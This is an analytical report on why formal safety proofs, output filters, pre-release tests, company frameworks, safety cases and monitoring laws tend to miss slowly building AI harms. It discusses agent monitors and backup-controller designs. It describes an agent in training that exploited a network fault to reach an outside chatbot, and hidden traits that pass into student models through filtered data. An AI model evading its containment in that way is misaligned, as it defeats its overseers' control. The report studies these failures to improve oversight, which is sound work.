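Employers who track young workers' skills can detect a loss only after it has begun. A mathematical proof could in principle rule out a harm before anyone uses the AI system, and some proofs hold for all time rather than for a fixed period such as four weeks. But even a valid proof will miss a delayed harm if the property it guarantees would still hold while the harm was building.

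### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods for backing up claims about AI safety with mathematics. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
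- The verifier checks the AI against the specification, using the world model to work out what its actions would do.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the roads, the weather and other drivers. The specification might limit the chance of a collision, and the verifier would try to prove that the car stays within that limit.

The result is a guarantee that if the world behaves as the model describes, the system will meet the specification, or break it with at most a stated probability. The verifier checks only what the AI does, so nobody has to understand how it works inside.

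Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires developers to model "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification, using cautious assumptions where possible. The relevance condition greatly weakens this requirement, which would otherwise cover every delayed harm in the previous sections. If a specification doesn't mention doctors' skill, the world model need not include it.

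### Drivers who adapt

If an autonomous car has driven a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this estimate could become invalid if people drove more aggressively around autonomous cars as they got used to them. They use the example to show the limits of testing, but a proof would have the same weakness if its world model treated other drivers' habits as fixed. The harm would occur through a slow pathway, in which the cars change how people drive and the new habits cause crashes.

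Their remedy is to have the world model list a range of things that drivers might do and require the verifier to show that the car is safe whichever of them happens. If the range includes aggressive driving, the guarantee still holds after the change in habits.

A wide range can limit what a system is allowed to do, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a car can brake at 8 meters per second squared and must always be able to stop within the gap ahead of it, ignoring reaction time. It can travel at up to 64 kilometers per hour if other drivers always leave it at least 20 meters, but only 32 if they might leave as little as 5. A model that allowed for every possible change in human behavior might permit only systems that do very little.

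Developers could also train a world model on data instead of writing it by hand. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) warns that trained models are designed mainly to predict and usually leave out the assumptions, causal links and operating limits on which a safety claim depends. A trained model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how worsening visibility affects a particular car. Delayed harm adds another difficulty because data from a system's first year of use contain no examples of what happens in its fifth.

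### Four reasons for blindness

A formal guarantee can miss a delayed harm because its horizon is too short. A bounded proof covers a fixed number of steps, while an unbounded proof covers every step for as long as the system runs. A bounded proof about the first month can be correct and still miss a harm that takes a year to appear. In cases of persistence, harm can continue after the system stops, so even a proof that covers the system's whole working life may be too short. Chlorofluorocarbons went on destroying ozone long after most factories stopped making them, and a proof that ended with production would have missed the later damage.

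The world model may also leave out the burden. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a guarantee for an AI that diagnoses disease. The specification requires accurate diagnoses and effective treatment, and the world model covers the human body and the environmental causes of illness. The model doesn't include the doctors, so a hospital could prove that its AI met the specification while its doctors were losing the ability to work without it. The sketch is only a few lines long, and a real project could add the doctors. But someone would have to think of adding them and then find out how quickly their unaided skill declines, which researchers don't yet know.

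Or the specification may leave out the party harmed. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification in the founding plan of a research programme at ARIA, a British public funding agency. In words, it is:

probability that someone in V is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI did nothing < 1 in 10,000

Whoever writes the specification has to choose V, the set of people who count. If V in a specification of this kind for the hormone DES had included only the women who took it, their daughters' cancers would not have violated the specification.

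The comparison with doing nothing can also hide harm. In the invented example from the section on skill, the doctor would have scored 70 without ever using AI, but after long use scores 78 with it and 62 without it. If the hospital renews its proof at that point, "doing nothing" means switching the AI off, so the comparison is between 78 and 62, and the AI appears to protect patients from a loss of skill that it caused.

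A proof about one model may not cover its successor. A student model can pick up a hidden trait that its teacher shows only under special instructions, so a proof about the teacher's ordinary behavior would not extend to the student. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safety claims state the version tested, the domain, the threat and the horizon.

Guaranteed safe AI offers some protection here, because a verifier can check a new model regardless of how its developers trained it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to save money by reusing world models and specifications for later systems. But if the first proof leaves out a burden, later proofs that reuse its world model and specification would leave it out too.

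The match between these reasons and the mechanisms of delayed harm is approximate, since most mechanisms can defeat a proof in more than one way:

| Why the proof misses the harm | Mechanisms most affected | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon is too short | Cumulative exposure, persistence | A one-month proof for a chatbot that people use for years |
| The world model omits the burden | Cumulative exposure, slow pathway | A diagnostic AI whose world model has no doctors in it |
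| The specification omits the party harmed | Later-generation harm, slow pathway | A coding tool whose specification covers its users but not the beginners whom employers stop hiring |
| The proof covers only this model | Later-generation harm, persistence | A student model with its teacher's hidden trait, or an altered copy of released weights |

### Fifty safe steps

An example shows how these reasons interact. Suppose a rule lets each step of an AI's work add at most 1 unit to a burden that never clears, and harm begins at 50 units. A system that adds 1 unit at every step causes harm at the fiftieth step, even though every step complied with the rule.

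| What someone tries to prove | For 40 steps | For all time |
|---|---|---|
| No step adds more than 1 | True | True |
| The burden stays below 50 | True | False |

Only the bottom right-hand attempt reveals the danger. Extending the per-step rule from 40 steps to all future steps does not help, because the rule does not mention the total. Adding the total to the model does not help either if the proof stops at 40 steps.

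When the last proof fails, the verifier can return a counterexample, here fifty steps that each add 1. The developer then has to change the system, for instance by adding a controller that blocks any step that would bring the burden to 50. With the controller in place, "the burden is below 50" becomes an invariant, a condition that holds at every step. The proof has two parts:

1. The burden starts at 0, which is below 50.
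2. If the burden is below 50 before a step, it is below 50 afterward, because the controller blocks any step that would break the condition.

The second part applies to the first step, then to the next, and so on without end. Two short arguments can thus cover an unlimited time, and no one has to simulate the future. But this system must eventually stop adding to the burden.

If a fraction k of the burden clears at each step, as in the burden equation from the first section, the system can keep running. With k = 0.02 and a burden below 50, less than 49 remains after clearing, and adding at most 1 keeps the total below 50, so the invariant holds without a controller. With k = 0.01, full exposure would carry the burden past 50, so a controller would eventually have to cut exposure to about half.

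The proof's usefulness depends on an accurate value of k. If the developer assumes 0.02 and the true value is 0.01, the proof remains valid while the real burden passes 50. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system as it runs and switching to a backup when observations don't match the world model. In this example, the model predicts a burden of 9.1 at the tenth step and the true figure is 9.6, a gap that would be easy to miss. By the fiftieth step the figures are 32 and 39, so a careful observer could notice the gap and still have time to act. This works only if the monitor measures the burden, because checking only whether each step complied would never reveal the problem.

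Checking each step separately can also miss harm that has already happened. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining an action as harmful if it led to a bad outcome and some alternative would have led to a better one. Once the burden has reached 60, removing any single step leaves it at 59 or more, so no step counts as harmful under a simple version of this test. They note that the full definition of causation is more complicated. Dalrymple's sample specification avoids the problem by comparing the AI's whole course of action with doing nothing.

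### Can short proofs be enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs about the real world will be feasible only over short periods. Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that short proofs can still be very useful, because a developer can run a system for a limited time and then shut it down unless the verifier approves it again.

This works for delayed harm only if each new proof starts from the burden left by the last period. Suppose the developer in the example keeps renewing a 40-step proof and always assumes that the burden starts at zero. Every proof would be valid on that assumption, but harm would begin ten steps into the second period.

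Ammann also describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, more cautious one serves as backup. Before each action, the verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterward. If it can't confirm this, the backup takes over. The verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead, but the backup's ability to recover is an invariant, so the guarantee has no time limit.

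A design that relies on a backup suits a power grid or an aircraft, but it is harder to apply to delayed harms because some of them damage the backup. In many workplaces, the backup for an AI is a person who can take over, and that person may be losing practice. A proof that assumed a doctor would always score 70 without the AI would not account for a drop to 62. Releasing a model's weights poses a different problem, because no backup can recall copies that other people hold. A verifier would have to treat publication as a step the system cannot recover from.

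### Small risks over many steps

Chance accumulates even when nothing physical does. If each step carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, and the steps are independent, the risk over a million steps is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

An AI that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. To keep the total risk over those steps below Dalrymple's 1 in 10,000, the risk at each step would have to stay below about 1 in 10 billion.

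Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and n is one million, that lower bound is only about 37 percent.

The risk over many steps depends on whether the risks at each step are independent. If the only danger is one mistaken assumption that causes a disaster at the first step or never, a million steps are no riskier than one. But if a system must pass a new proof every month, and each proof allows an independent 1 percent risk of failure, the system has a 70 percent chance of failing within ten years despite passing every proof.

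If every independent step carries the same nonzero risk of failure, failure is practically certain over unlimited time. A guarantee with no time limit therefore requires either an invariant that rules out the harm within the model or a risk per step that falls fast enough to keep the total risk small.

### Keeping a running total

Engineers already work with limits on accumulated exposure. One standard for power grids allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its normal peak for a total of no more than 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. Signal Temporal Logic, a widely used language for specifying how systems should behave over time, has no operator for adding up such intervals. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds one and applies the extended language to a small power grid and an artificial pancreas. Many brief spells of low blood sugar may harm a diabetic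 patient even if each one is tolerable.

However, a limit for each minute still lets time above the threshold add up over a lifetime. A device that used its full allowance every minute would spend 14 minutes a year above the threshold. That may be fine for electrical equipment, which can cool down in between, but a burden that never clears needs a limit on the lifetime total.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In the paper's example, an agent searches customer records, saves what it finds and emails a summary with the raw data attached. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak confidential data. The monitor tracks the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has seen and the highest power level of the tools it has used, and neither level can fall. It uses these levels and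 a measure of whether the agent's actions can be undone to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

In a test on 72 runs, the monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations and gave false alarms on 11.8 percent of safe runs. An AI judge that saw one step at a time caught 52.6 percent of violations and gave false alarms on 38.2 percent of safe runs. Letting the judge see the three most recent actions raised its detection rate only to 57.9 percent.

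The kind of task explains most of this result, rather than the counting of exposure. The monitor had information about each agent's kind of task, and nearly all the violations came from two of the four kinds, communication and data handling. Across all 357 runs, flagging every task of those two kinds without looking at any steps would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97 percent) and raised false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (12 percent). That is about as good as the monitor, but it doesn't show when a violation is near.

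In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, every agent that runs unsupervised forever eventually violates safety, because the model assumes that recorded exposure can only rise and that the agent always has some chance of getting worse. In the experiment, agents doing system administration or fixing code violated safety in only 3 or 4 percent of runs. The model is useful for calculating the risk over a stated number of steps.

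### Privacy as a budget

Differential privacy is the best-developed guarantee that counts cumulative exposure. It lets researchers publish statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one member. The database owner adds random noise to each answer, so that the answers would look much the same whether or not a particular person's record was in the database. For any possible answer:

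probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The number ε (epsilon) measures privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make an answer at most about 11 percent more likely, so one answer reveals very little about that record. But analysts usually ask the same database many questions, and *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) notes that privacy degrades as they do.

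The simplest composition theorem gives the total privacy loss by adding the losses from each query, so 100 queries at ε = 0.1 come to ε = 10. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) points out that in some cases no smaller total is possible without allowing an extra chance of failure. A total of 10 would let a probability change by a factor of about 22,000, which is almost no protection.

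If the owner accepts a small probability δ (delta) that the limit fails, the total is much lower. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the advanced composition theorem for k queries:

total ε = √(2k × ln(1/δ)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, with δ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05. The total is about 5.9, or a factor of about 350. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) proves a version that halves the second term, which lowers the total to 5.3.

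The advanced theorem gives a lower total because the losses from different queries partly cancel out, but for 28 queries or fewer at these settings, simple addition gives a lower one. These totals are upper limits on what someone could learn, so the real loss may be smaller.

A database owner can also limit the total privacy loss in advance, much as doctors limit a patient's lifetime dose of doxorubicin. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) analyzes privacy filters, which are rules for cutting off questions before the total exceeds the limit. The limit holds even if the analyst decides what to ask, and how much privacy loss each question will add, after seeing earlier answers.

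Privacy suits this treatment unusually well because it has an agreed unit, a theorem about how exposures combine, and a database owner who sees every question. But the owner's total covers only that database. If two companies hold data about the same person and each allows a privacy loss of 5, the combined loss could be 10 without either exceeding its limit.

For dependence or lost skill, nobody has an equivalent of ε, and hours of use are a poor substitute. A commenter on Ammann's article outlines a possible budget for manipulation. If the verifier proves that a problem has only one correct solution, the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer, so each use conveys at most one bit beyond the problem. If people are safe from manipulation below some total of N bits, a rule could limit them to N uses. The commenter adds that the safe total probably depends on how quickly the bits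 arrive, and that nobody knows a good value for N.

### What ARIA decided to verify

ARIA's programme is an attempt to build guarantees of this kind, and its aims have changed. In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and let it operate only within agreed limits. He hoped for an international consensus that the most powerful AI should run only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. For early demonstrations, he sought subjects that scientists already understood and could measure in detail and predict, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Slow social harms meet none of these criteria.

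In November 2025 the agency dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI to do the modeling and proving. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple explaining that ordinary commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the same abilities. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

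The second version of the plan followed in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved £18 million from training AI to building mathematical tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The tools are meant to serve a wider range of subjects than before, eventually including epidemics and the economy, but the first applications are in cybersecurity.

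Earlier research on formal verification produced seL4, a small operating-system core that held up under sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs also suit software that organizations keep for decades, because a proof remains valid as long as the program, the hardware and the assumptions stay the same. Formal verification could therefore prevent some of the lasting faults that AI-written code might otherwise leave behind.

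The plan covers society under the heading "stewardship". Ammann asks whether institutions can absorb the technology without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions working in human interests. This is very close to Kulveit and colleagues' concern about gradual disempowerment. The plan includes no proposal to prove anything about this risk. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a separate call for teams from the economic, social, legal and political sciences to work on how society should govern these systems.

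### Were the guarantees ever meant to cover society?

In her reply to critics, Ammann says guaranteed safe AI is no panacea. She thinks it is well suited to grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science behind them, but poorly suited to areas where the outcome depends on what individuals do. She does not consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe. On this view, it is unfair to criticize a proof about a firewall for not covering the training of young programmers, because nobody claimed that it would cover this.

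The reply is fair for the firewall but less convincing as a description of the original ambition. Dalrymple's 2024 plan called for models of "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments may cause harm", which would include the slow ones. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the critics Ammann answers, complains in the comments that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood areas when they discuss the method's feasibility, and about powerful AI in general when they explain why it matters. He acknowledges that these are often different advocates.

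*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a narrow world model is not enough, because an AI system needs models of the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It also argues that engineers must build these models from symbolic AI or ordinary software, because nobody can prove enough about a neural network. It would be hard to meet both demands. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both human-readable and highly accurate.

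A narrow guarantee can do harm when people read it too broadly. For example, a hospital that buys a "guaranteed safe" diagnostic system may not check whether the guarantee covers its own staff. It would help buyers see what is missing if developers stated the guarantee's time horizon, the people it covers, the burdens its world model includes and the version it applies to. This would take little effort.

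Even a careful reader of each guarantee can miss harms that build up across many narrow systems. Ammann expects the method to reach widely through many separate applications, and the 2026 plan describes a future in which AI works in areas that now need human oversight at every step. If the method succeeds, people will, with good reason, hand over more work, and they will practice less. Suppose 50 verified systems each took over a different 2 percent of the tasks from which beginners learn a trade. No such tasks would be left, even if all 50 proofs were valid. Differential privacy has a theorem for adding up privacy losses across queries, but no comparable theorem exists for the social effects of separately verified systems, and no single developer could see the total effect.

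## Which tests, safety cases and rules miss each kind of delay?

Hardly any AI system in public use comes with a mathematical proof of safety. Developers rely instead on output filters, tests, written policies and safety cases, and some governments add legal duties. All of these can miss delayed harm for the same reasons that proofs do, such as a short horizon or an unmeasured burden. The table shows how each one generally works today:

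| Guarantee | What people check | For how long | Who or what it covers | Delays it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | One request, reply or action | Seconds | That exchange | All four |
| Test before release | A model's behavior on chosen tasks | Until release | The model | Cumulative exposure, persistence, slow pathway |
| Company safety framework | Signs of a few severe risks | Before and after release | Anyone those risks could harm | Cumulative exposure, slow pathway |
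| Safety case for training | Evidence that a training run is under control | One run | The model and the systems it could reach | Cumulative exposure, persistence, slow pathway |
| Legal duty to monitor | Company assessments and reported incidents | While the model is in use | Anyone harmed in a reported incident | Cumulative exposure, slow pathway |

### Filters on single replies

An output filter is a program, often a second AI model, that blocks a reply or an action if it looks dangerous. Filters suit outputs such as instructions for making a weapon, which are dangerous the first time anyone reads them. They miss harm that builds up over thousands of acceptable replies. They can also miss a hidden trait in training data. Cloud and colleagues filtered the number sequences they used to train a student model, and the model still picked up a preference for owls from them.

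Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call the wider problem trajectory neglect. They define it as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. In their example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over several sessions the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps supplying them, until the person finds it harder to consider other explanations.

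Li and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to how hard these changes are to see. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous reply, but a gradual change in someone's outlook leaves no such record. Cause is also hard to establish, since a person who grows more isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because they are isolated. To measure a change in people, testers must first decide which outcome to follow, for how long, and compared with what.

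Testers can't conclude that a system is safe for sustained use just because they found nothing unacceptable in a sample of its replies. Sampling longer conversations doesn't help if they still score only the final answer.

This argument about what a test can support is sound, but it isn't evidence of harm. Li and colleagues take their mechanisms from research on social media, and they accept that chatbots may not have the same effects. The chatbot trials so far have mostly found small effects, some of which appeared early and then stopped growing. But even if sustained use is harmless, reading replies one at a time could not establish that.

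### Tests before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Before employees use a model for real work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to bypass security limits and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves. OpenAI runs more tests before public release, and outside testers examine the most capable models.

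These checks can catch some problems within minutes. In September 2026, an agent in training exploited a fault in the network setup to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that.

However, the checks that 日本時事新聞 describes all examine the model rather than its users. Employees who use a new model every day before its public release would be a convenient group to check for early signs of lost skill. OpenAI could ask some of them to take a short coding test without AI every few months.

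Academic researchers have also paid little attention to change over time. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) extracted 791 measures from 257 papers that proposed ways to measure whether AI systems follow ethical principles. Fifty-seven percent of the measures assessed the model, 43 percent its outputs, and only 25 percent how users interact with those outputs (some measures assessed more than one). Apart from a few papers that tracked energy use or carbon emissions, none explained how its measures could support long-term monitoring.

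The measures covered the slow pathway least well. Rismani and colleagues classed 205 of them as relevant to harm across society, but all of these concerned either the environment or people's understanding of AI systems, and none concerned economic or political harm. None of the papers traced a measurement of one component, such as a model, to harm that users later experienced.

The review's search ended in February 2024, so it missed later work such as Kirk's month-long trial. It also covered only published measures, and companies may use others internally. But it is good evidence that companies and regulators had few ready-made tools for measuring slow harm when they began to write their rules.

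An AI playing the part of a user could hold a year's worth of conversations with a chatbot in far less than a year. Li and colleagues recommend varying how often the simulated user repeats a request, the order in which it reveals personal details, the pauses between sessions, and whether the chatbot remembers earlier ones. Such tests could show that a chatbot becomes steadily more certain about a doubtful interpretation, or that it brings up something the user once confided in an unrelated conversation, but they can't show that a person would become dependent. Simulated distress may not predict how people will be affected, just as animal studies of fialuridine gave no warning of liver failure in patients.

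Tests before release are much better at catching later-generation harm, because each new model has to pass them itself. They will still miss a trait that nobody thought to test for or that appears only under a particular system prompt.

Persistence is harder to test for. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that people find new uses for a system after its release and change their behavior in response to it. A developer can repeat the tests later, but can withdraw a model that fails them only if the model is hosted.

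### Frameworks for severe risks

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These documents set out which dangers a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company won't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

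Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them. A series of these reports could in principle track a slow harm from one model to the next. But GovAI describes the policy as addressing potentially catastrophic risks, so the reports would probably cover dependence and loss of skill only if Anthropic came to see them as potentially catastrophic.

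OpenAI's second framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets its legal obligations, names the risks more precisely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four categories:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

None of these is dependence, loss of skill or the decline of shared knowledge. Harmful manipulation comes closest, since it includes efforts to undermine democratic processes, but it refers to deliberate influence campaigns, and OpenAI calls its approach to them exploratory. Loss of control means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition could miss the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because every model might still do what its owner asked.

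The framework's definition of severe harm includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". Slow harms can be far larger without meeting that test. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that the loss of India's vultures led to about half a million human deaths, 10,000 times the threshold, but these occurred over several years and many districts, with no single incident to investigate. The definition doesn't strictly exclude such harms, because the single incident is one example of severe harm. Still, a company is unlikely to look for a kind of harm that appears in neither the framework's examples nor its categories.

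Two of the framework's provisions could help with delayed harms. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would stop being valid. Length of use could be one of those conditions. If the evidence on dependence came from four-week trials, OpenAI could record that its conclusion covers four weeks of use and that it will review the conclusion when longer studies are published.

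### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says the aviation and nuclear power industries already use them.

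Aviation also shows that a safety argument can account for cumulative exposure. Repeated flights weaken metal, so manufacturers specify how many flights some parts may make before an airline must inspect or replace them. Doctors limit a patient's lifetime dose of doxorubicin for the same reason: the damage accumulates. A safety case for a chatbot could likewise state how many months of use its evidence covers.

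OpenAI's guidelines address a different danger, that a model might escape its containment or learn to deceive its overseers during a training run. A safety case about that danger might be entirely convincing and still provide no evidence about how the model will affect a user two years later. It could help with later-generation harm if developers had to include the origin of the training data, since they would then have to consider which earlier models wrote it.

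### Legal duties to monitor

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Its four categories are therefore a fair guide to how OpenAI interprets these rules, though a regulator could interpret them more broadly.

Some rules cover what happens after release. Rismani and colleagues describe the AI Act and the guidance of NIST, the US standards agency, as emphasizing thresholds for unacceptable behavior and continued monitoring. OpenAI learns of possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. After release, it investigates accounts for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, unauthorized copying of its models and misbehavior by the models, 日本時事新聞 reports. This follow-up could catch an agent that breaks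 into a company's network a year after release, but someone who slowly loses a skill has no incident to report.

Incident counts can mislead even when people report the harm. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with self-driving cars. US regulators collect crash reports, but a company whose cars drive more miles will have more crashes even if each mile is equally safe. Measuring risk requires dividing the count by exposure, which here is the number of miles driven.

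The risk of cumulative harm depends on how long each person has been exposed, so dividing by the number of users isn't enough either. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users develops a serious dependence during their first year and 5 in 1,000 in each later year. A fast-growing service with 900,000 new users and 100,000 older ones would have 1,400 cases that year, or 1.4 per 1,000. If growth then stopped and everyone stayed, the rate would rise to 5 per 1,000 the next year, although the product hadn't changed. The figures are invented, but any fast-growing service has mostly recent users. A regulator could correct for this by asking companies to report complaints by length of use.

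Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, objects more broadly to laws such as the AI Act that sort systems into risk categories. This approach assumes that regulators can list the risks in advance and that companies won't rearrange their products to stay in a lower category. The first assumption is a particular problem for slow pathways. A regulator assessing diclofenac as a painkiller for cattle would have had no reason to classify it as a public health risk. But Paz's evidence comes mainly from attempts to stop university students dropping out, so it illustrates how rules can go wrong but doesn't show how often AI rules do.

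### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In a passage quoted by Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), he suggests that developers initially wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

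Amodei made the proposal to prevent AI from building ever stronger successors without human understanding, so it would be unfair to judge it as a test for slow harm. But it would give people two or three extra months to study each model, and some delayed harms could appear in that time.

Patients given fialuridine went into liver failure after 9 to 13 weeks (63 to 91 days). A 60-day wait would have ended just before the first case, while a 90-day wait would have covered almost all of them. Among the suspected AI harms, the changes that Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues measured appeared within three or four weeks. The fall in unaided detection at the Polish clinics, if AI caused it, appeared within three months.

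The wait would be most useful for later-generation harm. Testers could train small student models on the new model's outputs and look for unwanted traits before anyone used those outputs to build a real successor. They could also retrain small models over several rounds to look for early signs of collapse, though small models may not behave like large ones.

Most of the slower harms would not appear within 13 weeks. The decline in Chinese students' exam scores emerged from 30 months of records, and an industry that stops hiring beginners may not run short of experienced workers for a decade. In the burden model from the first section, where 1 percent clears each week and harm begins at 50, the burden is only about 12 after 13 weeks.

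Successive waits would not add up to a longer study unless researchers followed the same people through all of them. Someone might use eight successive models over two years, each with its own 90-day wait. If the researchers recruited new participants each time, they would never see anyone with more than three months of exposure. The rule would also restrict only a model's use in AI research, so the public could use the model throughout the wait and build up whatever burden it causes.

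Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. According to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research to make future models more capable. Häggström considers this hopelessly short. If there were six generations of models, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

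Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement from January 2027 would postpone AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are median results from a model with very wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, the proposal would give institutions a little more time to notice slow changes, but far less than the years such changes may take.

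### What would detect each mechanism?

To detect harm from cumulative exposure, researchers need to follow the same people for a year or more and periodically test them without AI, ideally in a staggered trial of the kind Wang and Baiocchi propose. Averages can hide opposite effects in different people. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some and worse mood for others.

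These studies have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, the drop in the Polish study, a hospital needs about 820 unaided examinations before and 820 after, by the standard formula. To detect a drop half that size, it needs about 3,400 of each. Participants also drop out, and in the study of Character.AI users only 37 percent completed the second survey a year later. At that rate, researchers who wanted 1,000 people at the end of one year would have to recruit about 2,700, and for two years about 7,300.

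To catch later-generation harm, developers should test every successor from scratch, with several system prompts, and record where its training data came from. Vadlamani and colleagues note that people who evaluate AI often overlook the origin of data. The records should show which model wrote each batch, when, and which later models were trained on it. If a fault turned up in one model, its developer could then find the others at risk. White and colleagues' study of DES, which grouped women by birth year rather than by exposure, shows how much harder it is to measure an effect without records of exposure. A company's records can cover everything it generates itself, but they can't identify unlabeled AI-written text that it collects from the web.

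Because models persist, old ones need repeated tests. Governments or developers could retest widely used open-weight models every few months with new tools and against current software, and warn the people whose systems were exposed. They would also need a list of the products that contain each model, which nobody can compile completely.

Detecting harm from slow pathways requires measuring institutions. Vadlamani and colleagues list six kinds of post-release monitoring, taken from a NIST report, and say that monitoring effects on society often requires long-term studies by researchers from several disciplines. Suitable indicators include how skilled young workers are without AI and how fast programmers work with recently released tools. National statistics offices and professional bodies could collect these figures more easily than AI companies.

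The choice of indicator matters as much as the length of the record. Measurements of total ozone would have missed the ozone loss of the 1950s, and a country's average exam results might similarly hide a decline that was obvious among first-year apprentices. Data collection also has to start early, because nobody can go back and measure how well people worked before they had AI.

### Privacy, cost and the objection about delay

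Checking whether a chatbot is slowly changing a user requires keeping that user's conversations, or at least summaries of them, for a long time. These are often the most private records a person has. Li and colleagues warn that concern about how users change over time must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They recommend consent, secure access, limited retention and collecting no more than the study needs.

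Limited retention conflicts with long studies, because a company that deletes conversations after a month can't compare a user's first month with their twelfth. Companies already face a similar choice with misuse. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. For slow harm, the best compromise is probably to follow several thousand volunteers closely and leave everyone else's conversations alone. Volunteers may differ from other users, but a study of lost skill can test them directly, without using their conversations.

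Long studies also cost money, though companies already spend heavily on detecting faster harms. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin. A study of a few thousand people would probably cost a large developer far less than such monitoring. The hospitals, schools and small firms where skills may be eroding have much smaller budgets, and they would also have to pay staff to work without AI sometimes.

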